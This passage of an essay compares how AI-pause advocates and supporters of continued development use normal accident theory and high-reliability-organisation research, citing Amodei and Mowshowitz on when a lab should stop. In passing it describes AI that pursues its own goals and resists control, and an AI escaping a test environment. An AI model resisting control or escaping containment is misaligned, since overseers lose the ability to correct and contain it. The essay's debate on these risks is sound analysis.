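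Judging by these documents, people who want to pause or slow AI rarely rely on normal accident theory, even though Perrow is the best-known accident theorist to have recommended abandoning whole technologies. One likely reason is that many of them worry about AI that pursues its own goals and resists control, whereas Perrow described accidents that begin with small failures combining in ways nobody intended. They can argue for a pause because of that worry without claiming that every complex system will fail. The theory would also be awkward for them to use, since it doesn't predict when accidents will happen or how likely they are, and it covers chemical plants, which Perrow was willing to keep.

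Supporters of continuing have more to gain from HRO research, because they need a reason to think that good management will be enough. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that it could build AI safely. Mowshowitz doubts that Amodei has explained how he would find out that it couldn't. Amodei could answer by naming in advance the evidence that would make Anthropic stop, such as a second escape from a test environment after independent evaluators had approved the repairs. The evaluators' approval would mean little without full access, and Mowshowitz reports that companies have so far given evaluators less access than they promised.
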